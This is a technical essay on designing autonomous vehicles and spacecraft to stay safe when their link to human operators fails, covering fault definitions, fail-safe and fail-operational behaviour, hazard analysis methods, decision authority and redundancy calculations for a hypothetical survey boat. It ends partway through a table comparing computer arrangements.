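# Designing autonomous systems that stay safe and useful without external control

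## What it means for a system to run safely on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals without external control. Spacecraft, uncrewed ships, driverless cars and software agents all do this for periods ranging from a few seconds to several years. People still monitor, advise or command most of these systems, or order them to stop, through a communication path called the oversight link. Designers have to decide in advance what the system will do when that link delivers nothing useful. The system must remain both safe and able to do its job, so a design that stays safe by never operating is not enough.

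Autonomy requires more than automation, although people often use "autonomous" to describe systems that are only automatic. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) defines automation as a set of linked processes performing satisfactorily in a changing environment without human intervention. An autonomous system also governs itself, applying rules that are more abstract than the physical situation in front of it. An autopilot that holds a compass heading is automated, but a boat that abandons its heading because it can still finish a different part of its survey must also observe events, assess its own condition and surroundings, and choose between plans.

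A vehicle with nobody aboard is not necessarily autonomous, because a person may be steering it from a distance. In this arrangement, called remote operation, the vehicle has no driver if the link fails. In remote assistance, the distant person only advises or confirms, and the system continues to control itself.

### Why oversight disappears

Distance limits external control in a way that engineers cannot fix. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a controller on Earth always sees out-of-date information. *Engineering Resilient Space Systems* (Murray, Day and colleagues, 2013), the report of a study at Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies, treats this delay as a fixed limit on future missions. It also describes a budget limit, since destinations are getting harder while money for operations teams shrinks. One mission it examines, a tour of the Trojan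 asteroids, would spend its long cruise more or less in hibernation to save on operating costs, so hardly anyone might be monitoring the spacecraft even if its radio worked perfectly.

An autonomous system can lose its link when an antenna breaks, a satellite drops below the horizon, or an adversary jams the receiver with noise. Gorman and Payne list "Loss of communication or GPS" among the common operating conditions for an autonomous ship, along with low visibility and a fouled propeller. That seems right, since a designer who treats a lost link as a freak event will plan for it badly. A vehicle may also get no answer because a dozen vehicles are calling one operator at once, or because the operator has fallen asleep or left the room. An absent operator is especially hard to detect from on board because the link still passes every technical check.

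Losing the operator also removes a safeguard. Manufacturers ordinarily warn users about the conditions a system can handle, and Gorman and Payne point out that the user keeps the system within them. Without a user, the system must protect itself across a much wider range of conditions than its nominal one.

### An illustrative survey boat

A hypothetical boat, with made-up numbers, can illustrate the definitions. It is small and uncrewed, and it maps the seabed on a 200-hour voyage, cruising at 4 m/s (a little under 8 knots). Its sensors detect ships at 3 km. At cruising speed, it would reach a stationary ship at that distance in twelve and a half minutes, and would meet an approaching ship sooner.

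The boat's link to shore drops 10 times an hour, for 20 seconds on average. Over the voyage, that comes to about 2,000 interruptions and roughly 11 hours without oversight. But the boat travels only 80 metres during an average interruption. If it stops its engine, it drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a shipping lane 6 km away and reaches the lane in 3 hours 20 minutes.

Sea Hunter, a United States vessel launched in April 2016, is a real and much larger example of this kind of boat. Gorman and Payne describe it as the first unmanned ship able to make a long ocean voyage completely autonomously. When they wrote, the Office of Naval Research was still overseeing its operational tests.

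### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, using the standard definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

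On the survey boat, a corroded connector behind the compass is a fault. It may lie dormant for weeks. Once it corrupts the readings, the navigation computer holds a wrong heading, which is an error. The boat fails when it leaves its survey line. Many errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

The chain then repeats one level up, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. For example, a dropped link is a failure of the radio service but an external fault for the boat, whose own service may not have failed yet.

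Usage of these terms varies. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that couple computers to physical processes, Bulusu (2025) uses "fault" for a deviation in a signal, "error" for a deviation in the estimated state, and "failure" for the breach of a condition critical to safety or to the mission. By these definitions, the corroded connector is not a fault until the signal goes wrong. I think the older definition suits unattended systems better because it counts a dormant cause as a fault, and designers want to find dormant causes before departure.

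Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance, the ability to avoid failures while faults are present. Only maintenance needs an external agent, and they count reloading software remotely as maintenance. A boat out of contact therefore loses access to repair as well as supervision, and any damage it cannot work around remains until somebody reaches it.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

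In broad terms, a fail-safe system may respond to a fault by stopping, provided that the stopped state carries acceptable risk, and a fail-operational system can continue an essential function after a specified fault. But usage varies. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, cite 22 publications that use such labels without defining them, and the published definitions differ. Under some, a fail-operational car carries on as normal after a fault, while under others a core function need only last long enough to bring the car to a safe state. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if all its failures are, to an acceptable extent, minor ones, and their definition doesn't specify whether the system stops.

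Stolte and colleagues propose a stricter scheme that assigns a value *o(f)* to each combination of faults *f*. The value is 1 if the system stays in a safe state while providing its function, 0 if it stays safe but no longer provides the function, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the available performance, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a system without faults.

| Label | Condition | Illustrative case on the survey boat |
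|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A position receiver dies, a spare takes over, and the survey continues at full speed |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | Weed fouls the propeller and the boat surveys at half speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | The sonar dies, and the boat ends the survey and waits in sheltered water |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The engine dies for good and the boat drifts into the lane |

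The labels fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded each apply to a particular combination of faults at a particular level of the system. One example is an electronic steering system with two motors on one rack. If motor A develops a fault and stops producing torque, motor A is fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply the full nominal torque, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A manufacturer who advertises a "fail-operational vehicle" has not said which faults the label covers, and a single unsafe combination outside those faults is enough to make the claim false. Using "fail-operational" more loosely does little harm as long as the designer names the fault and the function.

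### Robustness and resilience

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. In *Principled System Architecture*, slides for the Keck study's first workshop, Rasmussen (2012) likens robustness to siege defence, with strong walls and plenty of supplies but not much freedom. Margins, spares and chances to retry protect a system against variation that its designers have prescribed. He argues that "retry or retreat" cannot handle every difficult situation, and that systems increasingly need to adapt as well.

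That extra ability is roughly what engineers mean by resilience, though definitions vary. Murray and colleagues list thirteen in an appendix, and Avižienis and colleagues give the word as a synonym for fault tolerance. The Keck report calls a system resilient if it continues to perform its intended functions when the assumptions behind its design turn out to be invalid. A system whose design assumptions were complete and never changed would not need resilience.

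*System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, a reference work for the profession, adopts the definition of resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". Adversity is anything that could degrade that capability, expected or not, and resilience includes avoiding it, withstanding it and recovering from it. Some practitioners count only what happens after adversity occurs, but Brtis and colleagues are among those who also include preparation.

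Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. If the survey boat rides out a gale that its designers planned for, it has shown resilience under the Body of Knowledge definition, but under the Keck definition it has only been robust, because no assumption has failed. If the boat instead finds an uncharted wreck and reworks its survey to map it, it is responding to a discovery, which the Keck participants counted among the changes that call for adaptation. But a discovery that threatens no capability is hardly an adversity in the Body of Knowledge's sense.

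The most useful part of the Keck account for a system out of contact is the condition that adaptation must happen faster than the effects of a change spread. If the effects spread slowly enough, people can supply the adaptation. When the Galileo spacecraft lost the use of its main antenna on the way to Jupiter, engineers on the ground had time to find workarounds, and the mission eventually met its science goals. That resilience came from the spacecraft, the ground system and the operations team together. Rasmussen, who lists Galileo with Apollo 13 and the Hubble telescope, notes that such rescues have so far depended on "many clever people and considerable luck". Murray and colleagues accept that a system adapting alone will cope with fewer failed assumptions than one with operators to help it.

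### Why a fault tree is not enough

An open-loop system follows a set procedure from its starting conditions, like a washing machine that runs on a timer whether or not the clothes are clean. A closed-loop system observes the results of its actions, compares them with a goal and corrects itself. Gorman and Payne argue that a system with no human intervention, even at the highest level of control, necessarily works as a closed loop, and that this changes how engineers should estimate its reliability.

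The traditional tool is the fault tree. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, such as "the boat loses propulsion", and traces it down through "and" and "or" links to elementary conditions whose probabilities are known. If two independent conditions each have a probability of 1%, an event that needs both has a probability of 0.01%, and an event that needs only one of them has a probability of just under 2%. This method works for an open-loop system, whose reliability depends only on carrying out the procedure under the stated conditions.

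A static tree does not properly account for the mechanisms a closed-loop system uses to contain a fault and restore the function. It also assumes that the analyst can separate how likely an event is from how bad it is. That assumption fails on the survey boat, where the same engine fault, with the same probability, can be minor or serious depending on how fast the boat detects the problem and recovers. If the controller restarts the engine within 10 minutes, the boat has drifted 300 metres and little has happened. If the restart takes four hours, the boat is already past the edge of the shipping lane.

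Gorman and Payne suggest remedies, including dynamic fault trees, which add time to the diagram, and simulation of the whole system as it evolves. Their article is a proposal and has no worked example to show how inaccurate a static fault tree would be for a ship like Sea Hunter. They also grant that the older methods work well for some questions, such as those about redundancy.

Feedback can spread errors as well as correct them. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope registers a rotation that is not happening, the estimator passes the bias on, and the attitude controller destabilises the aircraft by responding to it. This can happen even if neither the estimator nor the controller has a defect. Such failures are one reason for runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and backup controller take over before an untrusted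 controller breaks a safety limit.

### When stopping is not safe

When a factory press develops a fault, stopping it is usually the right response. Stopping is less dependable for vehicles, because a stopped boat drifts, a stopped car blocks the road, and an aircraft without propulsion or control comes down. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whose work Stolte and colleagues review, observed that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. Shutting down a flight computer, for example, does not make the aircraft safe.

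Whether a stopped system is safe also depends on what is around it. When a driverless car pulls over, other road users may have to adapt. Stolte and colleagues conclude that even a minimal risk condition, the stable state in which the remaining risk is as low as circumstances allow, can carry more risk than people accept. Continuing to drive can also be dangerous if the fault has disabled a sensor or weakened the steering. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict and force a trade-off.

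Brtis and colleagues list a "neutral state" as one technique, meaning a state in which operators can safely do nothing while they work out what to do. The survey boat has something like this, but only for a limited time. After an hour with the engine off, it has drifted 1.8 km and is 4.2 km from the shipping lane. If neither the link nor the engine comes back, it enters the lane 3 hours 20 minutes after stopping and cannot get out of the way. Stopping at every loss of the link would also halt the survey about 2,000 times, for interruptions in which the boat would drift 10 metres on average. A rule that always kept the boat going would send it on at 4 m/s through an outage of any length, whatever the cause.

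## Specifying what the system must handle alone

Neither always stopping nor always continuing works for the survey boat, so its designers have to settle in advance, decision by decision, what it may do without asking anyone. One workable order is to state the conditions in which the boat must operate, list the decisions those conditions will force on it, and compare the time each decision allows with the time a person would need. That comparison largely determines who should make each decision. The designers then check the result for hazards and turn what they find into testable requirements. In practice they repeatedly return to earlier steps, because a hazard often turns out to be a decision that nobody listed.

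### The operating domain

A system's operating domain is the range of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Road-vehicle standards call this the operational design domain, and ship designers have borrowed the term. *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, 2026) applies it to a freight ship that navigates the busy North Sea by itself while a shore centre supervises. The paper describes the weather, visibility and traffic the ship may meet, and separately describes the domain in which the navigation software should cope. If the ship leaves that domain, it enters a fallback state, in which it either follows a predefined response or gets help from shore.

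*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) focuses on situations where a ship is still inside the conditions of its voyage but outside those its automation can handle. A specification has to cover these situations because the ship will still be at sea when the waves get too high for its software.

Voutzoulidis and Tigkas set their limits in words rather than numbers. That is enough to demonstrate a method, but a boat can't compare "poor visibility" with a sensor reading. The survey boat's domain might, for example, be waves up to 2.5 metres, no ice, sensors that can detect a ship at 1.5 km or more, and a link in any state, including dead. Designers could easily make the mistake of requiring a working link, but the boat would then leave its domain every time the link dropped, about 2,000 times in a voyage.

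The system must also be able to measure, on board, whether it is within each limit. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) derives the measurements a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skidding, which requires the wheel speeds. By the same reasoning, a boat that must break off its survey in high waves needs a motion sensor. Without one, the boat will keep surveying outside its domain because it can't detect that the waves are too high.

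The specification should also list the failures the system will not survive, so that reviewers can more easily challenge the decision to accept them. In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, Bajwa reproduces a list of single failures that the designers of Cassini, the Saturn probe, exempted from their rule that no credible single failure should end the mission. The list includes a burst propellant tank, a short circuit in the cabling and a power interruption longer than 37 milliseconds. The designers granted exemptions where large design margins made the failure improbable.

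### Which decisions can wait for a person

Murray and colleagues compare the time limit on adaptation to the "time to criticality" that engineers use in hazard assessments, and note that reacting takes much longer when it involves operators. So for each decision, the designer needs to know how much time remains after subtracting the time the response takes.

For the survey boat, a ship approaching head-on probably leaves the least time to react. Suppose the ship travels at 8 m/s and the boat at 4 m/s. The boat detects the ship at 3 km and the gap closes at 12 m/s, so they would meet after 250 seconds. The boat needs 60 seconds to avoid the ship, 10 to turn and 50 to move 200 metres to the side. That leaves 190 seconds for any interruption of the link and for an operator to notice the alarm, understand the situation, choose and reply.

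The boat's outages last 20 seconds on average. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an outage lasts longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/20). For 190 seconds this is e^(−9.5), or about 0.000075. At ten outages an hour, a 200-hour voyage has 2,000 outages, of which an average of 0.15 would exceed 190 seconds. Roughly one voyage in seven would include at least one outage that long.

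That figure allows no time for the operator to respond. If the operator needs 90 seconds, any outage longer than 100 seconds is too long, and the expected number of these rises to about 13 a voyage. But a long outage does no harm unless a ship is coming. The link is down for 200 seconds in each hour, or 5.6% of the time. Because outage lengths are assumed to be exponential, the time left in an outage already in progress has the same distribution as the length of a new one. The chance that the link is down when a ship comes into range, and stays down for another 100 seconds, is therefore about 1 in 2,700. Outages that start after the ship comes into range add to this risk, but a designer looking only at these numbers might reasonably leave collision avoidance to the operator on shore.

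A single average for the whole voyage can hide long outages. Suppose 10 of the 200 hours are stormy, and the 100 outages in those hours average two minutes while the other 1,900 average just under 15 seconds. The boat still has 2,000 outages averaging 20 seconds and spends about 11 hours without oversight. But about 20 of the outages now exceed 190 seconds, compared with 0.15 before. A log of only the number of outages and their average length would look the same for both voyages.

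Storms also shorten the time available. Spray and waves clutter the radar, and if the detection range falls to 1.5 km, the ship arrives in 125 seconds and the boat has 65 to spare. The link is also down for a third of the time. The chance that it is down when the ship appears and stays down for those 65 seconds is about one in five, even without counting the time the operator needs to decide. These figures are invented, like the rest, but storms do weaken the link and the sensors together, so multiplying the separate probabilities of each failing gives far too small an estimate of the chance that both fail at once. The same weather may also leave several boats calling the same operator.

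Slowing to 2 m/s would give the boat only 300 seconds instead of 250, because most of the closing speed comes from the ship, and the slower boat would need longer to move aside. So the boat must avoid collisions by itself, though an operator who happens to be watching can still advise it.

### Who has authority

Bajwa, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes autonomy, the ability to make a decision, from authority, the permission to make it. Bajwa describes eleven levels of autonomy, from remote control to a fleet that achieves all its goals unaided. Each level has four parts: observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. At level 3, for example, a spacecraft diagnoses its own health in real time and can switch to a safe mode, but it still needs an operator's help to finish its plan. Designers can tune the four parts separately, though Bajwa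 warns that mixing them freely can produce a lopsided system. For example, a boat might have excellent sensors but no authority to turn.

When the time budget allows a person to make a decision, whether they should make it depends on the stakes and on whether the boat can safely wait.

| Decision on the survey boat | Time available (illustrative) | Authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
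| Avoid an approaching ship | 190 seconds, or 65 in a storm | Boat | The boat acts anyway |
| Restart a stalled engine | 3 hours 20 minutes before it drifts from 6 km into the shipping lane | Boat, though an operator may forbid it | The boat keeps trying |
| Abandon a survey line | Hours | Operator | The boat moves on to the next line |
| Cross the shipping lane | No deadline | Operator only | The boat stays on its own side |

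The boat may be able to cross the lane, but its designers withhold permission because waiting does little harm and a mistake could be serious. The last column matters as much as the others because, without it, nobody would make the decisions assigned to the operator when the link is down. The lost-link procedure sets how long the boat waits before it treats silence as a lost link.

Some faults don't need a decision on board. Bajwa describes spacecraft fault responses that range from doing nothing, to recording the fault and alerting operators, to switching automatically to safe mode. Beyond that, operators on the ground send a direct command, then a new command sequence, and in the worst case new flight software. She considers "no response" correct for some faults of very low probability or severity. This is sensible, because any automatic response can trigger at the wrong moment.

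Sharing authority creates its own hazards. The *STPA Handbook* compares a chain of command with a parallel arrangement, in which two controllers can both act on the same process. The parallel arrangement is faster, but each controller may assume that the other has acted. A chain makes responsibilities clearer, but it reacts more slowly and depends on the controller in the middle. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas's five causal scenarios include a conflict during handover between ship and shore centre and a communication delay that prevents the shore from intervening in time. *A systems approach to hazard identification* (2024), a study of a small solar- and wave-powered boat similar to the one here, takes account of changes in the level of autonomy during the voyage. A table like the one above may therefore need a version for each mode.

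Leveson and Thomas also distinguish control from obedience. A controller may have good reason to disregard a command in a situation its sender didn't foresee. For example, an operator who sees the survey boat's position two minutes late may unknowingly order it to stop in front of a tanker.

### Looking for hazards from the parts up and from the accident down

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) in five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, identifies the function of each, and works out how it could fail, why, and with what effect. The effect at one level becomes the failure mode of the component above it. The analyst then scores each failure and proposes a remedy.

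The score, called the risk priority number, is the product of three ratings from 1 to 5, for severity, probability and detection. For the compass on the survey boat, the failure mode might be a wrong heading, caused by a corroded connector, with the effect that the boat strays from its line. With a severity of 3, a probability of 3 and a detection rating of 4 (hard to detect), this failure scores 36 out of 125. A permanent engine failure might rate 5 for severity but only 1 for probability and 1 for detection, since the boat detects it at once, giving a score of 5. Designers who worked down the list by score alone would fix the compass first and might never reach the engine, so they should read the severity column separately.

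The direction of the detection scale also matters. In the scale Sulaman and colleagues print, a 5 means that existing checks will very probably catch the cause. This reverses the usual practice and would push hidden faults down the list. Whichever way the scale runs, the rating needs particular care for an unattended boat, because no mechanic is aboard to smell burning insulation.

FMEA considers one cause at a time. Fault trees, described in the previous section, handle combinations of causes by working down from an accident. Their most useful output is the minimal cut set, the smallest group of basic events that together cause the accident. If the survey boat relies on the shore to avoid ships, "ship approaching" and "link down" form a cut set of two. Once the boat can avoid ships by itself, the on-board function must also fail for this collision to happen. How much this third condition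 reduces the risk depends on whether the events are independent, which must be considered when choosing redundancy.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes fault trees as especially effective for systems dominated by hardware. In the North Sea study, Voutzoulidis and Tigkas apply them to a system that also depends on software, and trace a late avoidance manoeuvre to causes such as a failed radar, slow processing of sensor data and an inaccurate estimate of the ship's state. Several of the navigation and supervision functions have no validated reliability data, so they use the cut sets to show the structure of an accident, not to calculate probabilities. They call five pathways "dominant" but say that this implies no ranking.

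### Applying STPA to the command "stop"

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. A system can do harm even when every component works correctly. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, and works out what could cause each one.

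Leveson and Thomas describe four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table applies them to an autopilot's "stop" command. The engine stays off for as long as the autopilot holds this command. If "stop" were a single pulse, the last row would not apply, and the analyst would look for the same danger under a late or missing "start".

| Kind of unsafe action | Example on the survey boat | Hazard |
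|---|---|---|
| Not given | The autopilot does not command "stop" when a ship crosses close ahead and other vessels block a turn | Collision |
| Given | The autopilot commands "stop" while the boat is in the shipping lane | Boat unable to manoeuvre in traffic |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The autopilot commands "stop" too late for the boat to lose its way before it reaches the crossing ship | Collision |
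| Ended too soon or held too long | The autopilot holds "stop" until the boat has drifted into the lane | Boat unable to manoeuvre in traffic |

Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because the same command is harmless 6 km from the lane. It must describe the true situation, "while the boat is in the lane", and leave out the autopilot's estimate of the boat's position. A wrong estimate is one possible cause of the unsafe command, and an analyst who writes it into the context will overlook the others.

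The boat could stop in the lane because the autopilot's computer fails, because its position estimate wrongly puts it in open water, or because an operator sends the stop command based on old information. It could also stop with nothing on board broken, if somebody wrote the instruction "stop when the link drops" without an exception for the lane and the software follows it exactly. If the lane is 2 km wide, the boat needs 500 seconds to cross it, and with 10 interruptions an hour it would lose the link at least once in about three out of four crossings. An analyst filling in an FMEA row for the radio could easily write "boat stops" under effects and give it a low severity.

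The analyst must also consider how a correct command can go wrong before it reaches the engine. A common flaw is designing the autopilot to operate as if its last command worked, with no feedback to detect when it didn't.

Each unsafe action can be rewritten as a constraint, such as that the autopilot must not command "stop" in the lane. But the first row requires a stop when a ship crosses ahead and the boat can't turn, which could also happen in the lane. Someone has to decide which constraint takes priority. The *STPA Handbook* calls its four categories provably complete. That may be true, but it only means that there is no fifth kind of unsafe command, and the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe.

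### What comparisons of the methods have found

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether STPA finds every cause that older methods find, and more. Many safety engineers believe it does, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) repeats this view.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does nothing. One of them had already analysed it with STPA, and a second, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. By their count the two lists shared 13, leaving 9 that only STPA turned up and 8 that only FMEA did. (Their own item-by-item matching leaves 11 for STPA, because two of its broader hazards each cover two from the FMEA list.)

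The FMEA list lacked several hazards involving wrong or missing signals, such as unnecessary braking after a false collision assessment and a missing warning to the driver. The STPA list lacked eight hazards, mostly software and component failures of the kind an analyst finds by examining the parts one at a time. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed communication, while FMEA produced a ranking, for which STPA has no step. Neither list included any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, but the gap would be serious for a system with a remote operator.

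This case study used one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had five years of research experience. Still, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which should not happen if STPA's results are a superset of FMEA's.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran an older study that is closer to a proper test, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA yielded more distinct software safety requirements than either of the other methods but took longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. Because the main measure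 was a count of requirements and the participants were mostly beginners, the study is better evidence about how many requirements each method produces than about how many accidents it would prevent.

Work on autonomous vessels has not settled which hazard analysis method is better. *Reliability and risk analysis of hydrogen fuel cell propulsion on autonomous vessel* reports 40 design risks from a traditional hazard identification exercise and 44 unsafe control actions from STPA, but the totals aren't comparable because they count different things. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas use both STPA and a fault tree on one description of the ship, so "avoidance manoeuvre too late" appears as an unsafe action in the first and as a branch of the second. For the survey boat, combining methods seems a better use of effort than choosing between them, with STPA for commands and authority, FMEA for the connectors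 and pumps, and a fault tree for the few accidents that matter most.

Even a thorough analysis will miss things. A month after Cassini's launch, engineers pressurized its propellant tanks for the first time, and a regulator leaked so badly that they had to redesign part of the spacecraft's fault protection during the flight.

### Keeping the design and its faults in one model

All these analyses describe a design that can change. In model-based systems engineering, a project keeps its requirements, components and connections in one computer-readable model instead of in separate documents. Fault management, the on-board functions that detect a fault, contain it and restore service, has often been left out of that model. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* describes how engineers usually design a spacecraft that works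 when nothing goes wrong, and then a different group with its own models adds fault management as "a bandage fix". The two sets of models can disagree, and by the time fault management is added, it is late to prevent faults that a different layout would have avoided.

NASA paid the company Qualtech Systems to join the two. Its engineers used HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which a hub spacecraft and eight small satellites will measure turbulence in the solar wind. They described the subsystems and top-level requirements in SysML v2, the latest version of a standard modelling language, and added the causes and effects of failures. Software then translated the design model into a model of how failures spread, which mission designers used to generate a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. The analysis also produced recommendations, such as where to put sensors, which went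 back to the design model as proposed updates.

On the survey boat, the compass connector would appear once in such a model. If the designers moved the compass to a different power supply, they could regenerate the FMEA row and the fault tree branch from the model instead of relying, as they do today, on someone to remember that both exist.

NASA reports that the translation worked on early design information. It says the approach could lower costs but gives no figures for faults caught or hours saved, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. The generated analyses can also miss failures when the model is incomplete. For example, if nobody has recorded that the radio and the radar share a mast, the software will not identify that a storm could disable both.

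Bajwa writes that many subsystem leads are certain their subsystem is perfect and regard fault management as software that someone can add later. She recommends meeting with them early to discuss what could fail, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be, then turning those scenarios into detailed requirements.

### Requirements that somebody can test

A useful requirement states what triggers it, how soon the system must act, and what an observer should then be able to measure. "The boat shall respond appropriately to traffic" is not testable, because no trial could show that the boat had failed it. The *STPA Handbook* leaves blanks for the time limits in its examples, such as a brake command that must come within so many seconds of touchdown. A designer fills in those blanks from the time budget.

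Some engineers go further and write requirements in a form that software can check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 requirements that include choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Its engineers wrote the requirements using FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English with precise rules about time. Monitors then checked the requirements while the robot ran, and caught faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Trials on real hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

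Precise requirements take time to produce, and Bajwa puts verification alone at up to an hour per requirement on a medium-sized mission. That is a good reason to write few requirements and choose them carefully. For the survey boat, three might read as follows, with illustrative numbers. If they conflict, the first takes priority.

1. **Avoiding a ship.** When the sensors detect a ship that would pass within 200 metres, the boat shall begin to avoid it within 30 seconds, whatever the state of the link, and the ship shall pass at least 200 metres away. At the edge of the operating domain, with detection at 1.5 km, the boat has 65 seconds to spare before it must turn, so this limit leaves a margin of 35 seconds.

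2. **Stopping in the lane.** When the boat receives an order to stop inside the shipping lane, it shall be at rest with its engine off at least 2 km outside the lane within 14 minutes. From the middle of a lane 2 km wide, the journey takes 12 and a half minutes. A separate emergency stop cuts the engine at once anywhere, because the operator may have seen a swimmer near the propeller.

3. **Drifting while stopped.** When an ordinary stop order is in force and the boat's drift would carry it into the lane within 30 minutes, it shall restart its engine and be at least 2 km from the lane within 15 minutes. At 0.5 m/s the trigger comes 900 metres from the edge. Five minutes of restart attempts would cost another 150 metres, and the boat would then need a little over five minutes to get clear.

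## Choosing redundancy that fails independently

All three requirements depend on the survey boat's computer working. If the boat carries only one and it fails in the shipping lane, nothing on board can restart the engine or steer around a ship. Adding a second computer helps, but how much depends mainly on how often one event disables both.

In a standby pair, one unit does the work and the other takes over if it fails. A hot standby runs the whole time and can take over at once. A cold standby stays off until needed, which saves power, but it takes time to start. In a voting arrangement, three or more units run together and the system acts on the majority answer.

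The units can be identical, or they can be dissimilar designs built by different teams or suppliers for the same task. Functional redundancy goes further by giving the job to a different kind of part. For instance, if its compass failed, the boat could work out its course from successive satellite positions. An anchor could stop it drifting into the lane after an engine failure if the water was shallow enough for the chain.

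### Two computers and one shared cause

Suppose each of the boat's computers fails at a rate of 0.0001 an hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that a given computer fails during a 200-hour voyage is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 0.0198, which is about one voyage in 50. If two computers failed independently, both would fail during the same voyage with probability 0.0198², or 0.00039, which is about one voyage in 2,550.

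Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded compartment or a bug in the software they share. Engineers call this common-cause failure. These shared failures occur at a rate of 0.000005 an hour, so the probability of one during the voyage is 0.0010. Each computer also has a 0.0188 probability of failing independently, so the probability that both do is 0.00035. The total probability of losing both computers is therefore about 0.00135, and shared causes account for about three quarters of it.

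A third computer with the same shared weakness would lower the figure only to 0.00101. Keeping two computers but halving the shared portion, perhaps by giving the spare its own compartment and battery, would lower it to 0.00087.

The 5% is a guess, and designers of real systems often have no better estimate. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) doesn't supply the number, and Jones, Fretz and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*, say it misses failures in combination. They worked on Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that is often out of contact when it passes close to the Sun. Their version of FMEA had a separate severity category for identical redundant parts whose joint failure could lose the spacecraft, which at least makes a reviewer ask what could disable all of them.

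A standby is also useless if the boat fails to switch to it. The boat has to detect that the first computer has failed, then hand control to the second. If this changeover works 95% of the time, the pair's failure probability rises from 0.00135 to about 0.0023, an increase about as large as the risk from shared causes.

### Voting

A disagreement between two units shows that something is wrong, but not which unit is at fault. That can be enough when the system has a safe fallback. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay, and backup procedures let the aircraft fly on and land. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two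 programs disagreed. The survey boat has no comparable fallback in the middle of a shipping lane, which is a reason to consider a third computer.

Let *r* be the probability that one unit works for the whole voyage, and assume that the units fail independently. All three work with probability *r*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), since any one of the three could be the one that fails. A two-out-of-three vote succeeds in both cases, so its reliability is:

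*R* = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

Subtracting *r* gives *R* − *r* = *r*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1), which is negative whenever *r* is below one half. Voting is then less reliable than a single unit, because when each unit has probably failed, a majority is even more likely to have failed. For the boat's computers, *r* falls to one half after about 6,900 hours, or nine and a half months, so a voting triplet suits a 200-hour voyage. On a spacecraft that flies for years without repair, the triplet would become less reliable than one computer unless it could exclude failed units and keep running on the last working one.

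The table compares the arrangements for one voyage, assuming a voter that never fails.

| Arrangement | Failure probability, independent | Failure probability, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Hot standby pair, perfect changeover | 0.00039 | 0.00135 |
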